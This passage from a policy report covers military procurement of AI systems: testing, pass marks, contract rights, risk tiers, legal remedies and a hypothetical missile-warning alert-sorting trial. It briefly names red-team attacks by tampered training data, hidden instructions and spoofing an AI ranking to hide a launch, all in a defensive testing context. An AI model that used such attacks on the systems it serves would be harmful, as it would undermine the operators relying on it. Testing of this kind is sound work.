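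The assessment would have three parts. Testers would measure how often a model makes things up when given data like that it would see in service, which may be highly classified. They would watch operators use the model while tired, distracted or under pressure. Red teams would attack the model and its operators together, using known methods such as tampered training data and hidden instructions. The memo also recommends seats for DARPA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) on the Nuclear Weapons Council, or at least on one of its subcommittees. The council endorses military requirements, so people who understand AI could object to a bad requirement before anyone builds a system to meet it.

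These are the right subjects to test, but the memo sets no pass marks and doesn't explain what should happen when a product fails. It also puts CDAO and STRATCOM in charge of the assessments. CDAO has relevant expertise, but it also leads Agent Network and has orders to get new models to users within 30 days of release. STRATCOM would be the customer. The plan gives no role to the Pentagon's more independent operational test office.

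## What procurement due diligence should require

A buyer can write pass marks into a contract, along with what happens if a product misses them. It should do this early, because a company will agree to far more while competing for the work than after thousands of people depend on its product.

### Before the tender

The buyer should start by measuring how its staff do the job now. An air-defence headquarters that wants faster recommendations may find that its officers spend half their time waiting for a neighbouring headquarters to answer the telephone, a delay that no language model will shorten. If the buyer still needs a product after this check, the measurements become the baseline that every product has to beat.

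The buyer should also decide in advance which failure would end the purchase. For the drone gun, it might be firing at more than one friendly drone in 500. By the time the results arrive, officials will have spent money and announced the project, so they will have reasons to explain away a bad result. If the condition turns out to be a mistake, someone outside the programme should approve the change and record the reason.

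### In competition

Every bidder should take the same trial, on the government's machines, with cases no bidder has seen. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that the Pentagon run its own tests instead of relying on vendors, set safety thresholds that apply during procurement, and keep benchmarks in a shared repository. A separate practice set would let bidders sort out file formats without learning the answers.

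Testing every product on the same cases also makes a small trial more informative. In a hypothetical trial of 200 cases, product A gets 170 right and product B gets 156. If each had been tested on a different set of 200 cases, chance alone would produce a gap this large between equally good products about one time in 14. If both were tested on the same cases, the buyer can set aside the 166 that both got right or both got wrong. Of the other 34, A got 24 right and B got ten. Chance would produce a split this uneven only about one time in 41.

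Small companies are less able to afford a trial than large ones, so the government could pay each finalist a fixed fee. It should also hold back some test cases for a second run, because the winner's first result may have been partly luck.

### At award

The contract should give the buyer these rights before any money changes hands.

| Right | What the contract should say |
|---|---|
| Named configuration | It lists the full configuration that passed, including parts from other companies. The vendor gives notice before changing any of them |
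| Access | Evaluators of the buyer's choice can see the instructions and logs and, for the most dangerous uses, the training data and the model's internals |
| Logging | The buyer stores every input, output and action on its own machines |
| Retesting | The buyer can repeat any test, and the vendor pays if its own change made the test necessary |
| Publication | The buyer can share results with other agencies, allies and legislators, and publish an unclassified summary, without the vendor's approval |

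Vendors will probably resist giving access to internals most. A buyer can give up that access for a harmless product, but without logs and retesting rights it cannot tell whether the product still works.

### At acceptance and in service

The last large payment should depend on how well ordinary users perform the mission with the named configuration, and on a red-team report with the details set out earlier. If the vendor's engineers help the users during the trial, the results will not show how well users perform without that help. This could easily happen, since OpenAI describes placing engineers with security clearances inside the government to help it use the company's models.

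Once the product is in service, the vendor should report incidents within a fixed number of days, including those at other customers, because a fault at a bank may also affect a ministry that uses the same model. Test results should expire when any of the triggers described earlier occurs. The buyer also needs to be able to stop using the product, so it should keep its data in a form that another product can read. Its crews should practise working with the product switched off for one shift a month, because the right to cancel is of little use if they cannot work without it.

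### Three tiers

The amount of testing required before purchase should depend on the worst harm an error could plausibly do before somebody catches it. A tool that searches maintenance manuals, for example, does not need to be tested with 3,000 staged attacks.

| Tier | Example | Evidence before full use | Who tests | In service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: staff can notice and undo an error cheaply | Searching maintenance manuals | A few hundred of the buyer's own questions, compared with the present search tool | The buyer's staff | Spot checks and a yearly retest |
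| Medium: an error can damage an operation, but people usually have time to catch it | Recommending which computers to cut off from a network | A trial with planted intrusions, with and without the tool, and a red team | People outside the programme | Constant logging, and a retest after each change |
| High: an error could kill people or influence a decision that nobody can reverse | Sorting missile-warning alerts | Staged attacks, trials with ordinary crews, planted errors and a red team with inside access | A body independent of both the vendor and the programme | A retest before each change, and regular practice without the tool |

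The tier depends on how a model is used, so the same language model can be in all three. If mechanics start asking the manual-search tool to diagnose a warning radar during an alert, that use belongs in a higher tier, and the buyer needs to retest the tool or block that use.

American civilian policy has a single threshold, which counts AI as "high-impact" if its output is the primary basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as human life, critical infrastructure or classified assets. Most of the military products discussed so far would meet that threshold, so it would not help a defence ministry decide where to spend its testing money. A vendor could also argue that its tool only advises, and so is never the "primary basis" for a decision. The experiments on automation bias are a good reason to reject that argument.

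### Which rules already require this

Four documents contain parts of this list, but each has a gap where nuclear and battlefield systems are concerned.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office known as M-25-22, sets rules for how federal agencies buy AI. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, according to the OECD. It exempts the intelligence agencies and any AI that forms part of a "national security system". In US law that term covers intelligence work, weapons, and the command and control of forces, but not routine business such as payroll. The memo could therefore apply to a Pentagon payroll assistant but not to a missile-warning tool.

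The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies buy from, proposed an AI clause in March 2026. The draft covered change management and performance standards, and would have overridden sellers' commercial terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). GSA then postponed the clause and extended the comment period, as GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports. A revised version of 17 June focuses on protecting government data that language models process. It was still a proposal on 20 July, when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described it. Even if adopted, the revised clause would not cover a classifier that reads infrared signals.

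The UK Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), comes closest to covering military systems, because the ministry wrote it for its own forces. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, suppliers must show that they are competent and provide assurance for their products, including the origin of the data. Programmes must also add AI risks to their safety cases and deal with hostile attacks. But the publication is an internal directive, so it applies to suppliers only through their contracts.

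In 2025, IEEE, the engineers' association, published standard 3119 on government purchases of AI. It covers the process from defining the problem to monitoring the contract, but is voluntary.

| Requirement | Nearest existing rule | Where the rule stops |
|---|---|---|
| Need, comparator and a failure that ends the purchase | M-25-22 requires a mixed team to list risks, and strongly encourages performance-based requirements; IEEE 3119 covers problem definition | National security systems are exempt, and IEEE 3119 is voluntary |
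| Hidden data and one trial for all | M-25-22 asks for realistic demonstrations and tests | Only "where practicable", with the same exemption |
| Access and logging | JSP 936 requires assurance and data provenance; M-25-22 encourages documentation | The buyer still has to write specific rights into the contract |
| Named configuration and retesting | GSA's March draft covered changes and performance | GSA narrowed the draft, which was still not in force in July 2026 |
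| Publication | No clear rule in the four documents | The parties negotiate it |
| Operational and adversarial acceptance tests | JSP 936 requires safety and security work; US law requires operational tests of major programmes | JSP 936 is British, and small American purchases can avoid the US law |
| Incident reports, expiry and exit | M-25-22 promotes monitoring and warns against dependence on one vendor; IEEE 3119 covers monitoring | The exemption again, and the buyer has to set the deadlines and triggers |

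### Other transactions

The Pentagon buys much of its newest AI through "other transactions", binding agreements that Congress permits for research and prototypes and that are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. Standard contracts include clauses on inspection, data rights, audits and termination. In other transactions, the two sides negotiate these terms, so a buyer who doesn't ask for the test logs may have no right to them.

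The Pentagon can also move from prototype to production without another competition, provided it held one for the prototype and the company completed the prototype successfully. The parties should therefore define success by test results. If they define it as delivering a working demonstration, the company could win a production contract without anyone having measured how often its product is wrong.

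OpenAI's award shows that this kind of agreement can also favour the buyer. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the government committed just under $2 million of a possible $200 million at the start. The contract database HigherGov later recorded an extension from June 2026 to June 2027, with the potential value rising by one dollar to $1,999,999. According to Biometric Update, whether the four companies' awards continued to later phases would depend on performance and relevance to the mission. With only 1 per cent committed, the department could have dropped a failed product cheaply, provided it could tell that the product had failed.

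### What the released contracts say

In July 2026 Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the safeguards in its AI contracts. Two months later The Intercept published more than 400 pages about the July 2025 awards, which it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act.

Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". A tester could not measure any of these without the details that the air-defence claim needed. The documents provide for briefings on benchmarks and performance, which would still be the vendor's own evidence, and for the companies to forecast risks. The government blacked out the deliverables. Biddle mentions no pass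 mark, comparator or outside tester, though all of them could be in the redacted text.

The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section. That is weak evidence that those companies face less oversight, because OpenAI's was the only contract for classified networks that The Intercept had received.

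The documents also led to a dispute about refusals, which occur when a model declines to do what a user asks. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one version of OpenAI's contract included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was the department's draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the final agreement leaves it out. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. A later version has redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

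A low refusal rate is a poor measure of performance by itself. Suppose officers send a model 1,000 requests and it should decline 50 of them, because the order is unlawful or the data cannot support an answer. A model that never declines would have a refusal rate of zero but get all 50 wrong. A buyer should separately count the requests a model wrongly refuses and the requests it answers but should have declined.

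Training a model to refuse less produces a new configuration, so tests of the public version may not apply. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* uses a fictional case to show how disputes arise when a supplier's limits, fast procurement and operational need conflict. Including the supplier's limits in the trial would reveal much of that conflict before anyone signs a contract.

### Remedies when a claim is false

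A warranty entitles the buyer to a remedy, such as a repair or refund, if a promise about the product proves untrue. Software companies usually promise little and limit their liability. A useful AI warranty would repeat the tested claim in full, for example that version 4.2, with the listed settings, omits an aircraft from fewer than one summary in 100. Few careful companies would promise that error rate in untested conditions.

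Staged payment is simpler because the buyer keeps the money until it sees results, and doesn't have to prove anything in court. It also discourages bids from companies that privately doubt their product will pass. Suppose a contract is worth $10 million, taking part costs a company $4 million, and the company privately gives its product a 20 per cent chance of passing. If the buyer pays 80 per cent at award and the rest on acceptance, the company expects to receive $8.4 million, so it bids. If the buyer pays 20 per cent at award, the company expects $3.6 million and stays away, while a competitor that is 90 per cent sure of passing expects $9.2 million. However, a start-up with a good product may run out of cash while it waits, which is another reason for the buyer to pay companies to take part in trials.

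The US False Claims Act applies when a company knowingly makes a false claim for government money, or a false statement that matters to the payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim, and a whistleblower who sues on its behalf receives a share. The Act is easiest to enforce against precise statements. The government's case is weaker if officials knew about a problem and kept paying, because that suggests the problem did not matter to them. A buyer should therefore record which of the vendor's statements it relied on.

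Secrecy can defeat a False Claims Act case. Nira Schwartz sued TRW under the act over its software for telling warheads from decoys. A court dismissed the suit after the government invoked the state secrets privilege, so it never decided whether her allegations were true.

Regulators can also act on exaggerated claims. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, sued Evolv Technologies, whose AI-powered scanners look for weapons at places such as school entrances. The commission alleged that Evolv had exaggerated the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. It cited a school where the scanners had missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. Evolv settled without a trial, and a court order bars it from making such misrepresentations. It also had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

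The commission sued two years after the stabbing. Regulators also choose their own cases, so a defence ministry cannot count on them to investigate its vendor. Securities regulators similarly protect investors. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false statements about their use of AI. A company that tells its shareholders about military test results it never achieved runs the same risk.

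### The objection from speed

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy argues that moving too slowly is more dangerous than fielding imperfectly aligned models. Besides its 30-day rule for new models, it set up a board that can waive internal requirements but not statutory ones. A department that holds this view will see a five-stage list of requirements as a source of dangerous delay.

One version of the objection is that burdens drive good companies away. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies. They considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting methods, which Bowne ranks among the biggest obstacles. They preferred quick, flexible, negotiable agreements that let them develop a product iteratively with the customer. Bowne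 recommends wider use of other transaction agreements.

Companies that dislike fixed requirements and unfamiliar regulations may not object to being tested. A shared trial with government data takes a company less work than extensive documentation, and repeated testing suits the way these companies say they work. Much of the existing paperwork also produces little evidence. Kuehnert and colleagues found that the GovAI Coalition checked vendors' forms mainly for completeness and left each government to judge whether the answers were accurate. Replacing such a form with a two-week trial could be faster and more informative.

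Governments can also save time before the trial. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) calls for a system that can buy AI as quickly as operations require. It describes a £900 million British framework that has already put 26 suppliers under contract for decision-support software. Because the general terms are settled, a buyer can spend its time comparing products.

The part of the objection about delay is harder to answer, and in some cases it should prevail. Suppose a new planning tool would save each of 100 headquarters ten staff-days a month if it works, but each would lose 20 staff-days a month correcting its mistakes if it doesn't. The government can field the tool everywhere and find out after six months whether it works, test it for six months first, or give it to ten headquarters for three months and keep good records. The table shows the expected net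 saving over the first year.

| Chance that the tool works | Field everywhere at once | Test first | Limited fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2,400 staff-days | 3,600 | 5,340 |
| 95% | 10,800 staff-days | 5,700 | 8,805 |

Limited fielding is better unless the government is more than about 81 per cent sure that the tool works. Above that, fielding it everywhere is better, so the department's impatience makes sense for low-tier tools with a good record elsewhere. The calculation assumes that officials will withdraw a bad tool once they learn it is bad, and that its mistakes only waste time, so it cannot justify early fielding where a single mistake could start a war.

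### An alert-sorting tool for a missile-warning station

In this hypothetical purchase, a company tells an American ground station that its AI "halves the time to identify a threatening launch". This use falls in the high tier. If the station bought the tool through an "other transaction" agreement, none of the four documents would require it to run the tests that follow.

Officers at the station examine about 1,000 events a day. They usually keep up, but when sunlight glints off clouds, as many as 60 events can be waiting at once. The current software sorts the queue by brightness, and during these surges officers take a median of 80 seconds to open a real launch event. The company's tool would reorder the queue, and officers would still open every event. The rewritten claim is that ordinary crews on night shifts will take a median of 40 seconds or less to open a real launch event during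 a surge.

The station also won't buy a product unless tests show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it leaves fewer than one attack in 1,000 outside the top ten places in the queue. The present software leaves out about nine in 1,000, but officers know that brightness is a crude guide, so they keep looking further down. The limit for a new product is stricter because officers may stop looking below the top of a list that is almost always right.

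Three companies bid. Two teams each write 1,500 simulated attacks without seeing each other's work, and testers insert the attacks into recordings of real surges.

| Product | First team's attacks outside the top ten | Second team's attacks outside the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Present software | 13 | 14 |
| Bidder A | 0 | 9 |
| Bidder B | 0 | 0 |
| Bidder C | 31 | 40 |

Bidder C's product is worse than the software the station already has. Bidder A's product would have looked perfect if the first team alone had written the test. Bidder B's product passes, but if all three products had a true failure rate of one in 1,000, there would still be a 14 per cent chance that at least one got through 3,000 attacks without a failure. The station therefore tests Bidder B's product on 3,000 new attacks, and the product passes again.

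For the operational test, 60 officers work through surges on night shifts, and a random half of them use the tool. The median time to open a real launch falls from 80 seconds to 35 with the tool, so the company's claim holds. Testers then plant an error by putting an attack in fiftieth place. Of the 30 officers using the current software, 28 open it within five minutes, compared with 17 of the 30 using the tool. The company adds an alarm that sounds when any event has waited three minutes, and 29 of 30 new officers then find the planted attack. The true rate could still be as low as 83 per cent.

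A red team finds that an enemy could light a cluster of fires to push an attack out of the top ten. The company changes the ranking, and 400 further attempts, some of them new, fail. Because the system now has a new configuration, the station has to repeat the staged attacks and the crew trial, and it gets similar results.

| Evidence | Buy | Limit | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged attacks | None outside the top ten in 3,000 fresh attacks | None, but the attacks cover only some kinds of missile | Failures above the limit, or none fewer than a simple rule would produce |
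| Crew speed | The whole 95 per cent interval meets the claim | The tool helps only in surges | No clear saving |
| Planted errors | A large trial shows that officers catch them as often as without the tool | A small trial suggests that they do | They catch fewer, even with the alarm |
| Red team | No success after the fix | Success needs access to the station | Someone outside the station can still hide an attack |
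| Contract | All the rights in place | Access to internals still under negotiation | The company refuses logs or retests |

The trial with planted errors was too small to justify buying the tool outright, so the station limits its use. One station uses it for six months, with the brightness list on a second screen, and shares none of the tool's output with anyone outside. Each officer works one shift in four without it. The agreement ends after six months unless the station renews it, and the company receives most of its money only then.

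Space launches give the station about six real cases a week, or roughly 150 in that time. If the tool puts all of them in the top ten, this shows only that it misplaces fewer than about 2 per cent of such launches, which is far too weak a result to replace the staged attacks. But if it misplaces even two, the station should stop using it. A tool that fails less than one time in 1,000 would misplace two or more in only about one in 100 such periods, so the simulated attacks probably made it look better than it is.
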